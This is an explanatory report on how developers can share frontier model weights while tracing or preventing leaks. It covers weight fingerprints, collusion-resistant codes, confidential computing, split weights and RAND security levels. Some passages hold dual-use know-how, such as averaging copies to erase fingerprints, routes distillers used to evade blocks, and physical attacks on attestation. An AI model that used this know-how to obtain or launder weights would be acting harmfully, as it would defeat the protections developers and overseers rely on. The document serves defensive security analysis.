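Members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences received preview tapes of films in contention for the Oscars, each with a new digital mark that linked it to its recipient. By early 2004 many of these films had appeared on the internet, some before their release in cinemas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), most of the films it listed had gone to Carmine Caridi, an actor and Academy member for about 22 years. He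 had passed around 60 films a year to Russell Sprague, a man in Illinois, for at least three years.

Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement that April (U.S. Department of Justice, 2004). According to TV Technology's *Academy boots actor involved in screener controversy*, the Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi, who had broken a signed agreement, and two studios sued both men.

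The Academy had known Caridi for two decades and had his signature, but neither prevented the leak. Investigators used the marks to trace the tapes to him, but had to find Sprague by other means because the tapes had not been issued to Sprague. The case is stronger evidence that marks help trace leaks than that they deter them, since Caridi passed on marked tapes, though he may not have known about the new marks.

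### Putting a code into the weights

Marking a model takes three steps.

1. The developer chooses a different code for each partner. Twenty partners need at least five bits (ones and zeros), which give 32 combinations. Real codes are longer, so that a few damaged bits don't point to the wrong partner.
2. The developer makes small changes to the weights that represent the code, and sends each partner its own version.
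3. If a copy leaks, the developer reads the code from it and looks up the partner.

*DeepMarks* (2018) was an early scheme for putting a separate code into each user's copy of a neural network. Embedding the code is the hard part, because careless changes to the weights make the model worse. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that avoid this problem by rearranging the weights without changing the model's outputs. Other methods make changes too small to matter, or changes that take effect only on secret inputs.

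*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark small enough to leave the model's performance almost unchanged. The watermark changes 50 rows of the table that turns pieces of text into numbers. The developer solves equations to choose new values that make a calculation with one user's secret key give a result close to zero. To trace a leaked copy, the developer repeats the calculation with every user's key and looks for the key that gives unusually small results.

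In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained a model to complete certain secret, ordinary-looking sentences with a sensible but uncommon word. The developer can test a suspected copy by sending it those sentences, without seeing the weights. This is useful if someone is selling access to a leaked model.

The most thorough recent test is in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026). Many current models divide part of their work among smaller networks called "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Liu and colleagues used the router's choices to encode which partner a copy belongs to. In their standard version, a code has 16 positions, each with one of four symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight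 changes, one for each symbol at each position, and makes a partner's copy by adding the 16 sets that spell that partner's code. When the input begins with a secret trigger, the router picks an expert it would otherwise rarely use, and that choice reveals one symbol.

For the smallest model, training the 64 sets took 1.3 hours on one data-centre chip, and each new copy then took less than a second to make. A developer with 20 partners could easily do this, even if it took far longer for a frontier model.

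| | Guo and colleagues | Nasery and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 2 to 8 billion | 8 billion in the main tests | 7 to 30 billion |
| Recipients | 100,000 (calculated) | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Effect on quality | No clear change on ten tests | Little loss with 24,576 secret sentences | 96.9% of accuracy kept on four tests |
| After further training | About 99% chance or better of tracing (calculated) | Over 60% of 8,192 sentences still worked | At least 98% of symbols readable |
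| Colluders traced | Up to 8 in the best case | 3 | At least one of up to 5 (10,000 recipients) or 30 (100 recipients) |

Losing 40% of the secret sentences would hardly matter, because about 4,900 would still work and an unmarked model should give the expected word at most a third of the time. The drop in model quality matters more. The 96.9% is an average, and one of Liu and colleagues' five models fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test. Partners who want a frontier model for its last few points of performance might object.

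The marks mostly survived compression. Guo and colleagues detected every mark after cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4, except in the smallest model, where detection fell to 84% in the multi-user version. Liu and colleagues recovered the codes at 3 bits per weight by comparing the leaked weights with the unmarked original. The same method recovered every code after they removed up to half the experts in the marked layers, although reading the codes from the router's choices had become unreliable by then. *SEAL* (2025), which embeds codes of 64 or 256 bits, reports that only about 1% of bits were wrong on average after further training, compression and merging with other models. Two random 64-bit codes differ in about 32 places, so one or two errors would not cause one partner's copy to be mistaken for another's.

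These results are encouraging, but some of the test conditions were mild. Liu and colleagues used only about 600 examples for further training. Guo and colleagues used up to 100,000, but calculated their tracing rates from how many marked rows remained recognisable. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), researchers have mostly tested whether marks survive ordinary use, and have done little systematic work on holders who want to defeat them. Liu and colleagues tested against some hostile holders, but assumed that these had limited computing power and could not train an equivalent model. That assumption is reasonable for a business that breaks its licence, but not for a rival laboratory or a government, which are among the likelier thieves of frontier weights.

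### When several copies come together

A fingerprint is easiest to read if the leaked file comes from one partner's copy. Partners who collude can find parts of the mark by comparing their copies and seeing where they differ. They can also average the copies, so that if the mark raises a weight slightly in one copy and lowers it in the other, the result falls in between and no longer shows either change. A thief who steals copies from two partners can do the same.

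Giving every copy its own random mark is not enough to stop partners from hiding the source of a leak by combining their copies. *BlackCATT* (2026) tested several ways of disturbing separately marked copies, and averaging two copies damaged the marks most while keeping the model accurate. The averaged copy may not match any recipient, as *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found for image generators. That paper's design is meant to make the combined model useless.

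An older solution is to choose the codes so that any mixture of them still incriminates someone. Boneh and Shaw worked this out for software, documents and images in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*. Their basic code is simple enough to show for four partners, here with blocks of four bits:

| Partner | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 2 | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 |
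| 3 | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |

Before marking the copies, the developer shuffles the 12 positions into a secret order, the same for every copy. Suppose partners 1 and 3 compare copies. They see eight positions where their copies differ but can't tell which belong to block 1 and which to block 2, so any mixture of ones and zeros they choose will be spread about evenly over the two blocks. Only partner 2 has different bits in blocks 1 and 2, so an even spread clears partner 2. Any ones in block 1 show that partner 1 took part, because nobody else has ones there. If block 1 has no ones, block 2 will probably have few or none either, while block 3 is still all ones. Only partner 3 has different bits in blocks 2 and 3, so partner 3 must have taken part.

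Blocks of four bits are too short in practice, since an uneven spread could easily arise by chance and lead to a false accusation against partner 2. Longer blocks fix that but make the code longer, and the length of the basic code already grows with the cube of the number of users. Boneh and Shaw also had a version for small groups of colluders, but its length still grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders.

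Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, cut the code length to roughly its square root by making the codes random. For each position, the developer secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each partner a 1 there with probability p. When a copy leaks, the developer scores every partner at each position where the copy has a 1. A partner who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a partner who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).

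If p is 0.1, for instance, a partner who shares the 1 gains three points, and a partner who doesn't loses a third of a point. An innocent partner shares it one time in ten, so the gains and losses cancel out on average (0.1 × 3 = 0.9 × 1/3). The colluders' scores rise because every 1 in the leaked copy came from at least one of them. The developer accuses anyone whose score passes a fixed threshold.

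Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, restate the original length as

m = 100 · c² · ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ bits,

where c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent partner, and the brackets mean rounding up. With c = 3 and ε at one in a million, ln(1/ε) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. The chance that all three colluders escape is below ε^(c/4), or about 0.003%.

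To keep the chance of accusing any innocent partner among 20 at one in a million, the developer divides ε by 20, which raises the code length to 15,300 bits. Even if each bit changed one weight, the code would alter fewer than two in every million weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Later codes are shorter. Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, derived a length of about π²·c²·ln(n/η) bits for n users and a false-accusation chance η, or roughly 1,500 bits for the same 20 partners.

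Length is therefore no obstacle for model weights. But the proofs assume that colluders leave a mark unchanged wherever their copies agree. This is reasonable for a film, because nobody can see a mark that all the copies share. Someone who trains a model further can change weights everywhere, including those that carry shared marks, so the guarantee depends on how well the marks survive that training. Nasery and colleagues left the combination of further training and collusion to future work.

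Liu and colleagues' standard code carries only 32 bits, far fewer than Tardos's formula requires, but it can still expose colluders because averaged weights show how many of them had each symbol. They tested only averaging, whereas Tardos's proof covers any choice the colluders make where their marks differ. The number of colluders they could trace also fell as the number of recipients grew, which favors a group as small as 20 laboratories.

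The developer has to decide how sure it should be before it accuses anyone. Blayer and Tassa consider a false accusation much worse than a missed pirate, and would accept missing the pirates half the time or more, because film pirates usually reoffend. A partner that leaks a frontier model may never need to do so again, so the case for using a longer code that rarely misses the leaker is stronger for weights than for films.

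### Whom a trace accuses

All of these codes identify the partner that received the copy. Liu and colleagues allow for people who obtain the weights illicitly, in which case the code identifies the partner they took them from. In the earlier example, an intruder copied version 1 from partner 8. A fingerprint in the posted file would identify partner 8 with near certainty, even though partner 8 was the victim. The evidence would be the same if one of the developer's employees had kept partner 8's copy and leaked it.

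Some invented numbers show how much hacking limits deterrence. Suppose each partner has a 1% yearly chance of a leak, made up of 0.25% for deliberate leaks and 0.75% for hacking. If fear of exposure prevents half the deliberate leaks, the total falls to 0.875%, and the yearly chance of at least one leak among ten partners falls from 9.6% to 8.4%. That reduction is worth the few seconds it takes to fingerprint each copy. But hacking's share of the remaining leaks rises from 75% to 86%, so the better fingerprints deter deliberate leaks, the more likely it is that an accused partner was hacked.

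A trace should therefore start an investigation. Partner 8 can search its machines for an intruder, perhaps before version 2 arrives, and the other partners are largely cleared. Access logs and interviews can then help establish what happened, as the FBI's inquiries did with Caridi. A trace can also support a lawsuit, especially if the contract makes partners liable for careless leaks as well as deliberate ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 agreement put unlimited liability on partners, but such a clause is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whose copy leaked.

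The developer also needs access to the leaked model. Liu and colleagues expect it to obtain the weights through a court order or on the grey market, or to query a public service that seems to run the model. The developer would have neither kind of access if a spy agency ran the stolen weights on its own closed network. The agency would also have little to fear from a fingerprint, which would identify the partner whose copy was stolen.

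Nor does a trace bring the model back, because the leaked copies keep working.

### Fingerprints in a network with no centre

Friend-to-friend sharing also makes leaks harder to trace, because the developer may never meet most of the members. If laboratory A receives a copy marked with its fingerprint and passes it on to laboratory B, B's copy carries the same fingerprint. If B is hacked and its copy leaks, the fingerprint will identify A, not B.

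The developer could prevent this by preparing every copy itself, but it would then have to know every recipient. An intruder who found the developer's list of codes would have the membership list that the friend-to-friend design was meant to avoid. Alternatively, A could add a second mark before passing the model to B. Tracing would then go link by link and depend on each laboratory keeping honest records and agreeing to share them. A laboratory that had leaked the weights could claim to have lost its records. For a dozen or so partners, a single list kept by the developer seems clearly better, even though it gives up some secrecy and makes the developer more of a central authority than the rules of trust-only sharing allow.

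The ban on eviction further reduces the benefit of tracing. The Academy could expel Caridi once it knew what he had done, but a network in which nobody can remove a member lacks this most direct penalty and has to keep the culprit even after identifying it. The prospect of exposure is still some deterrent, since the laboratory may face a lawsuit and other organisations may refuse to work with it. An innocent laboratory with an intruder still inside is even harder to handle, because it does not deserve a lawsuit but should not receive another model until it has dealt with the break-in.

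The developer could still decline to send version 2 to that laboratory, but another member might secretly pass on its own copy. If the developer had also marked the copies of version 2, that member would be taking a risk, because the fingerprint in a leaked copy would identify it.

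## Letting partners use a model without giving them a usable copy

Eviction, fingerprints and deletion requests all leave a partner with a working copy of the model. A developer can avoid this problem by never handing over a usable copy. It can keep the weights and answer partners' requests itself, install the weights at a partner's site inside hardware the partner can't open, or split the weights so that no partner has enough to run the model. Each method still requires trust, but it changes who has to be trusted and what an attacker gets by breaking into one partner's systems.

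### Remote access

A partner with remote access holds a credential, usually a long secret string that its software attaches to every request. An intruder who steals the credential from the partner can use the model until the developer cancels that credential. In the earlier example, cancelling partner 8's credential in April would have ended its access to version 1 as well as version 2.

The partner loses some privacy this way, because its requests now go to someone else's machines. NVIDIA describes the usual options as a trade-off between an API, which protects the developer's model, and downloaded weights, which protect the customer's data. It adds that customers with heavy workloads dislike unpredictable metered bills. NVIDIA sells the hardware it recommends as a solution, but its description of the trade-off seems fair.

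The partner also loses independence, because the developer can change the model, suffer an outage or have to obey a government order, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found when it lost access to Mythos. For an outside evaluator, the worst loss may be the ability to inspect the model. The evaluator can't study the model's internal calculations unless the developer builds a way to do so, and can't repeat last year's test if the developer has retired last year's model.

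Users can still copy some of a model's abilities by training another model to imitate its answers. Laboratories routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass as ordinary customers.

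In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The agencies said the companies got around blocks by spreading their requests over cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and by switching routes automatically when a developer blocked one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would have left between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges.

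Vetted partners are easier to watch than thousands of false accounts, but some have good reasons to send many requests. A small evaluator sending 10,000 requests a day would take more than four years to reach 16 million, while a cloud company passing on a million a day would take 16 days. The developer could hardly tell from the cloud company's volume alone that something was wrong.

The developer can also make each answer less useful for training. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, suggest returning only the most likely words instead of the probability of every word, withholding the model's written reasoning, adding a little noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. They proposed these measures for special hardware, but most would work equally well for an API. But an evaluator might need the details that these measures hide.

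### Sealed hardware at the partner's site

Confidential computing is meant to let a partner run the model in its own building without being able to read the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists the properties that matter: even the operating system can't read the environment's memory, debugging tools don't work inside it, and the hardware can produce a signed report of the software running there. Checking that report before sending secrets is called attestation.

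NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the process, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them, and writes a policy listing the hardware and software it approves.
2. The partner receives the encrypted files and starts the software on its own server, with the processor and AI chips in their protected mode. Nobody at the partner can read the weights at this point.
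3. A checking service sends the server a new random number. The server returns signed reports on its processor, AI chips and software, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The service compares the reports with the developer's policy. It refuses if, for example, someone has changed the firmware or switched off a security feature.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the protected environment over a secure channel.
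6. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The partner's staff can still start, stop and monitor the server. They can also replace the protected software in an emergency, but this doesn't give them the key. As NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* explains, if the repair changes a component that the reports cover, the key service releases no more keys until someone reviews and approves the change.

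Eviction now affects files the partner already has. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, once the developer disables the key, decryption fails the next time the software starts, and the model doesn't run. In April, Partner 8 would still have its encrypted copy of version 1 but couldn't open it. However, a server that is already running presumably has the key in memory and could keep going until its next restart. To evict partners faster, the developer would have to make the software renew its permission every day or every hour, and an internet failure could then stop an innocent partner's work.

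Who runs the key service also matters. In NVIDIA's process, the developer loads its keys and the rules for releasing them into a system on the partner's premises. This suits a laboratory with no internet connection, but to evict a partner, the developer must be able to change the rules on a machine in that partner's building. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key service or flaws in the software that runs the model inside the protected environment.

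Sealed hardware could also restore some of the inspection that remote access takes away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two countries could evaluate a model on such hardware, running only code that both had approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. A developer and an outside evaluator could do the same. The evaluator would run its tests on the real weights and leave with the results.

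### What the protection costs in speed

Protected mode slows a model down, but estimates differ widely. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of output, which shrank as the chip was given more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger penalty on the same type of chip, in tests that kept a fixed number of requests running by starting a new one whenever one finished. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine.

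| Test | Chip | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference*, running a model | H100 | 4–8% less output |
| Wang and colleagues, running a model | H100 | Unprotected chip handled 11.5–20.2% more requests |
| Asad and Grunseid, running a model with well-tuned software | B200 | About 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, running a model with standard software | B200 | 30–40% penalty |
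| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% penalty |

Users may notice the delay more than the lost output. When Wang and colleagues sent requests at a fixed rate, the first piece of an answer took 22% longer to arrive with the smaller of their two models and 28% longer with the larger.

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown to communication. Calculations inside the chip run at nearly full speed, but the computer has to encrypt its commands to the chip and the data passing between chips. This added about 12 millionths of a second to each command. In a test with about 181 commands per step of a model's output, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one batch, the step took only 4% longer. The 30% to 40% penalty therefore looks like a problem that good engineers can fix.

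For the hypothetical trillion-parameter model that cost $48 an hour to run on 16 rented chips, a 3% overhead would add about $1.40 an hour and a 20% overhead about $9.60. A partner that could afford the chips would probably not refuse a frontier model over the added cost.

### A partner has the machine in its own building

The more serious weakness of sealed hardware is that the partner can open the server's case, whereas a remote thief has to attack through its software. *TEE.fail*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access could defeat protections in current server processors from Intel and AMD. NVIDIA's protected mode relies on those processors, so the researchers could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, SecurityWeek reported.

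That second result is serious for a developer because the key service releases the key based on the signed report. A partner that could produce a false report might therefore receive the key on an unprotected machine, and would then have a usable copy of the model.

The manufacturers do not plan to close this gap in existing products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because the feature was never designed to withstand physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. This may be reasonable for a cloud company, which guards its own data centres and has little to gain from stealing from its customers, but it is less reassuring for a partner's own server room. RAND's scale for protecting weights runs from SL1 to SL5, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the top two levels, which cover theft by states,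 require the protected environment to resist physical attack.

Sealed hardware still helps against the more common kinds of compromise. Suppose, as before, that each partner's 1% yearly risk consists of 0.25% for deliberate leaks and 0.75% for hacking. If sealed hardware stopped 90% of hacks and no deliberate leaks, each partner's risk would fall to 0.325%, and the yearly chance of a leak among ten partners would fall from 9.6% to 3.2%. With fingerprints, that chance was 8.4% under the same invented figures. Sealed hardware would probably stop some deliberate leaks too, because an employee who wanted to sell the weights could no longer just copy a file and would need rare skills and time alone with the server.

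However, all the sealed servers depend on the same few chip makers, so one flaw in a widely used processor could expose every partner at once.

A developer could add physical supervision by sending inspectors, installing cameras or requiring that the server be kept in a guarded data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for security technology that isn't ready yet. A partner that wanted its own machines for independence might object to inspectors.

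### Scrambled memory and secure weight modules

Researchers are trying to make it harder to steal weights from the hardware that runs them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a gap in the protection of current AI chips. NVIDIA's protected mode controls who may read the chip's main memory but does not encrypt its contents. Programs for running models also store the weights there in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who obtains the raw contents can work out which numbers belong to which part of the model.

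A program called CloakLM removes this order by shuffling the weights within and between the model's layers and scattering them across the chip's physical memory. It also limits the spare capacity on the connection that a thief could use to copy them out. The software that runs the model uses a map to find the weights, with almost no loss of speed. A thief who copied the weights without the map would still have to work out their order.

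Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM does not protect against someone who controls the operating system of the server that runs the model, so it is a poor choice by itself for a server the partner controls. It fits better in a rented data centre, where the developer runs the software and the danger comes from other customers or from staff with access to the machines. It might also be useful inside a trusted execution environment, which would hide the map from the partner. Jain and colleagues present it as a complement to confidential computing.

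A secure weight module would go much further. It would be a sealed device that holds the weights and does all the model's calculations itself. It would accept inputs and return outputs, but its circuits would have no instruction for copying the weights out. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research before publishing their agenda in July 2026. The group ranked such a module eighth among the most important priorities in AI security, and confidential computing fourth.

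A secure weight module would give attackers much less to target than a trusted execution environment. Even the best of these environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers. The developer could write the weights only once, to an area of memory that fixed circuits would keep separate from the area handling inputs and outputs. The enclosure would detect attempts to open it and would then erase its secrets.

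Nobody has built a tamper-resistant module that holds the equivalent of a full AI chip, as this design requires. The modules that banks and governments already use to guard encryption keys contain fairly simple chips. Gekker and colleagues quote estimates of 18 months to four years just for tamper resistance against states, and expect the complete module to be several years away. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation.

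### Splitting the weights

Sealed hardware holds the whole model in one place and is meant to keep the partner from getting at it. Designers who split the model among partners instead assume that someone will get into one partner's machines, so they make sure those machines don't hold enough for a usable copy.

The classic method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose one weight is the number 7, and the developer wants any two of three members to be able to recover it. The developer picks a random step, say 40, and adds it to 7 once for member 1, twice for member 2 and three times for member 3. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. In symbols, member x receives

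f(x) = 7 + 40x (mod 101).

The shares are 47, 87 and 26 (since 127 − 101 = 26). Members 1 and 2 can compare their shares, see that the step is 40, and subtract it from 47 to get 7. Member 1 alone learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight from 0 to 100 has exactly one step that would have produced 47.

The members can also calculate with a weight that none of them knows. To multiply it by 4, each member multiplies its own share by 4.

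| Member | Share | Share × 4 | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 87 | 72 |
| 2 | 87 | 45 | 36 |
| 3 | 26 | 3 | 0 |

The step from 87 to 45 is 59 (45 − 87 + 101 = 59). Subtracting 59 from 87 gives 28, which is 7 × 4. The members have found the answer without reconstructing the weight.

The last column shows how members can replace their shares so that a thief can't steal one this year and another the next to satisfy the two-member rule. The members add a second set of shares that stands for zero, here 25, 50 and 75, to their existing ones. The new shares still give 7, because the step is now 65 and 72 − 65 = 7. But a thief who combines member 1's old share, 47, with member 2's new one, 36, gets 58. The group can evict a member in the same way, by replacing everyone's shares except that member's. The evicted member's old share is then useless without another old one, so the remaining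 members must delete theirs.

This is close to ideal in theory. One compromised member yields nothing, and a leak takes two, as under the two-member rule. Eviction also covers models the group already has. The obstacle is the storage required, because each share is at least as large as the weight it hides. If a group shared the hypothetical 1,000-gigabyte model this way, three of its members would each store at least 1,000 gigabytes of random-looking numbers.

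The communication is worse, because the members would have to exchange data at every layer of the model for every piece of text it produced. Multiplying a hidden number by a known one, as in the example, needs no messages, but a language model does this only at the start. After that, the intermediate results have to stay secret too, since anyone who saw enough of them could work out the weights. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires messages between the members. So do operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero, because no member can tell from its own share whether a number is negative.

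A related technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate directly with encrypted numbers, so a partner could in principle run a model it couldn't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models need.

### Models that no participant can extract

A less demanding way to split a model is by layers. Each participant holds a stretch of consecutive layers, called a stage, runs its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next participant. Ordinary pipelines like this already work over the internet, though slowly. Petals, for example, produces about six tokens (words or parts of words) a second from a 70-billion-parameter model. Ordinary pipelines don't protect the weights for long, because each stage is readable and a patient thief can collect the stages one at a time.

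*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repeatedly changing the stages so that parts taken at different times don't fit together. Long and colleagues work at Pluralis Research, a company that wants strangers to pool their computers to train large models and share the income. That plan would fail if any participant could take a copy of the finished model.

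As a toy example, suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The two participants agree on a random number, such as 2. The first changes its 6 to 12 and the second changes its 5 to 2.5, so the stages still multiply by 30 together. A thief who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would have stages that multiply by 15 instead.

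In a real model, the random number is a matrix T, a large square table of numbers. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next, the participants replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, where T⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes T. The changes cancel out because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. The participants then discard T and repeat the process 30 seconds later with a new one. For the larger model that Long and colleagues tested, T has about 4.2 million entries, far too many to guess.

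Long and colleagues estimate how much scrambling helps against an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names. Let p be the share of computers the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of changes so far (a count here, not the matrix). The attacker's chance of collecting every stage is about (pRT)^S without scrambling and about (T − 2)(3pR)^S with it. For p = 1%, R = 5 and S = 10, the attacker would probably have every stage after about 20 changes without scrambling. With scrambling, the chance is about 0.6% after a year of changes every 30 seconds.

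Their tests used models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before, provided the participants kept a high-precision copy of their stages. At one change every 30 seconds, the method added about 3% to running time and 10% to memory use. When the researchers joined layers taken at different times, the result was no better than a model with random weights. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch.

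Having to pay 60% of the training cost of a frontier model would deter almost everyone, but nobody has shown that the figure holds for models that large. It may also be lower for a small group. Long and colleagues scrambled the connections between all adjacent layers. If ten laboratories shared a model, each would hold a long run of layers that still fit together, so a thief would have only nine connections to repair. The tests were simulations on one machine, and the security depends on most participants being honest.

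Laboratories that know one another would have an advantage, because none of them could leave and come back under a false name. A thief would need access to all ten at about the same time to copy the whole model. The layout also suits a friend-to-friend network well, since each participant sends data only to its neighbours in the chain. But every laboratory has to be online for anyone to use the model, unless several hold the same stage. A hospital's data would also pass through all the other participants in partly processed form.

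Splitting the weights also creates a safety problem. Long and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody holds the full weights, nobody can easily inspect them or shut the model down. A developer that splits a model it has already trained can avoid this by keeping the original, but that copy can still leak, as it can with remote access and sealed hardware.

### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What one compromised member yields | Effect of eviction | Main costs | Who must be trusted |
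|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | The whole model, permanently | Stops later versions only | Little beyond the hardware to run it | Every member, its staff and its suppliers |
| Remote access | Use of the model until the developer cancels the credential, and answers for training an imitation | Ends all use at once | Partners lose privacy, independence and deep inspection | The developer, with partners' data and continued access |
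| Sealed hardware | Use of the model; possibly the weights, if the attacker has physical access and enough skill | Stops the model at the next key check | About 1–20% of speed in most tests, up to 40% with untuned software | The chip makers, whoever runs the key service, and whoever guards the machine |
| Split weights | One part, which can't run alone | Makes the member's old part useless once the others change theirs | Prohibitive for secret sharing at frontier scale; about 3% extra time for scrambled stages in simulation, plus network delays | Enough members not to combine their parts, and whoever holds the original |

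## How weights are shared today, and when trust is enough

In 2026, developers that keep their frontier models private still place the weights with a few outside organisations, mainly cloud companies, government laboratories and customers who want a model in their own data centres. Some of these organisations seem to hold usable copies, which leaves the developer relying on contracts and trust.

### Who holds frontier weights

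Cloud companies matter most because they serve other firms' models to so many customers. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running such models, Amazon copies a developer's model software into accounts that Amazon's team runs and the developer can't enter. This keeps customers' questions private from the developer, but it also means Amazon guards the copy. Unless the developer keeps the decryption key, a host in this position is technically able to use the copy, even if its contract forbids it.

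In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards delivered model weights in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identifies the model as o3, then one of OpenAI's newest. It runs on Venado, a supercomputer that is on a classified network and serves researchers from three weapons laboratories, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025).

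Neither announcement mentions sealed hardware that would prevent Venado's administrators from accessing the weights. If there is none, Los Alamos has a usable copy that OpenAI can't switch off remotely. The laboratory is still probably one of the safer places to keep the weights, since its staff hold security clearances and work behind guarded fences.

OpenAI made a different arrangement with the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only service for classified work. OpenAI runs and updates the safety filters, keeps its own cleared engineers involved and does not install models on "edge devices", such as computers aboard weapons. It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. The company doesn't specify who owns the servers, but the department appears to have access to the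 model without holding a usable copy. Civilian agencies have the same kind of access through an approved version of ChatGPT, as Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

Google offers customers more independence by providing its Gemini models on servers in their own buildings, including servers with no internet connection. It protects the models with NVIDIA's confidential computing. These customers have the weights file on their premises, but they don't have a usable copy as long as the hardware protection works.

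### RAND's five security levels

Most current standards for guarding weights derive from RAND (2024). For that report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. It sorted attackers into five groups by resources and asked the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each group. The scores helped determine the protections needed at each security level, with a defence against a method assigned to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use it.

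| Level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins and what the strongest states could do, though most considered insiders a serious risk. It is hard to call a partner safe against states when the experts don't agree on what that would take.

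RAND recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. Trust-only sharing increases the number of both systems and people. RAND's 38 attack methods include exploiting less secure additional copies of sensitive data and exploiting access that the organisation itself has approved. A partner with a full copy creates both openings, even if it behaves impeccably.

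RAND also pointed out that most uses of a model don't require the freedom to read all its weights. A developer can therefore ask each prospective partner what it needs to do that a restricted interface wouldn't allow. The cloud company and the laboratory with no internet connection have good answers, but many other partners probably don't.

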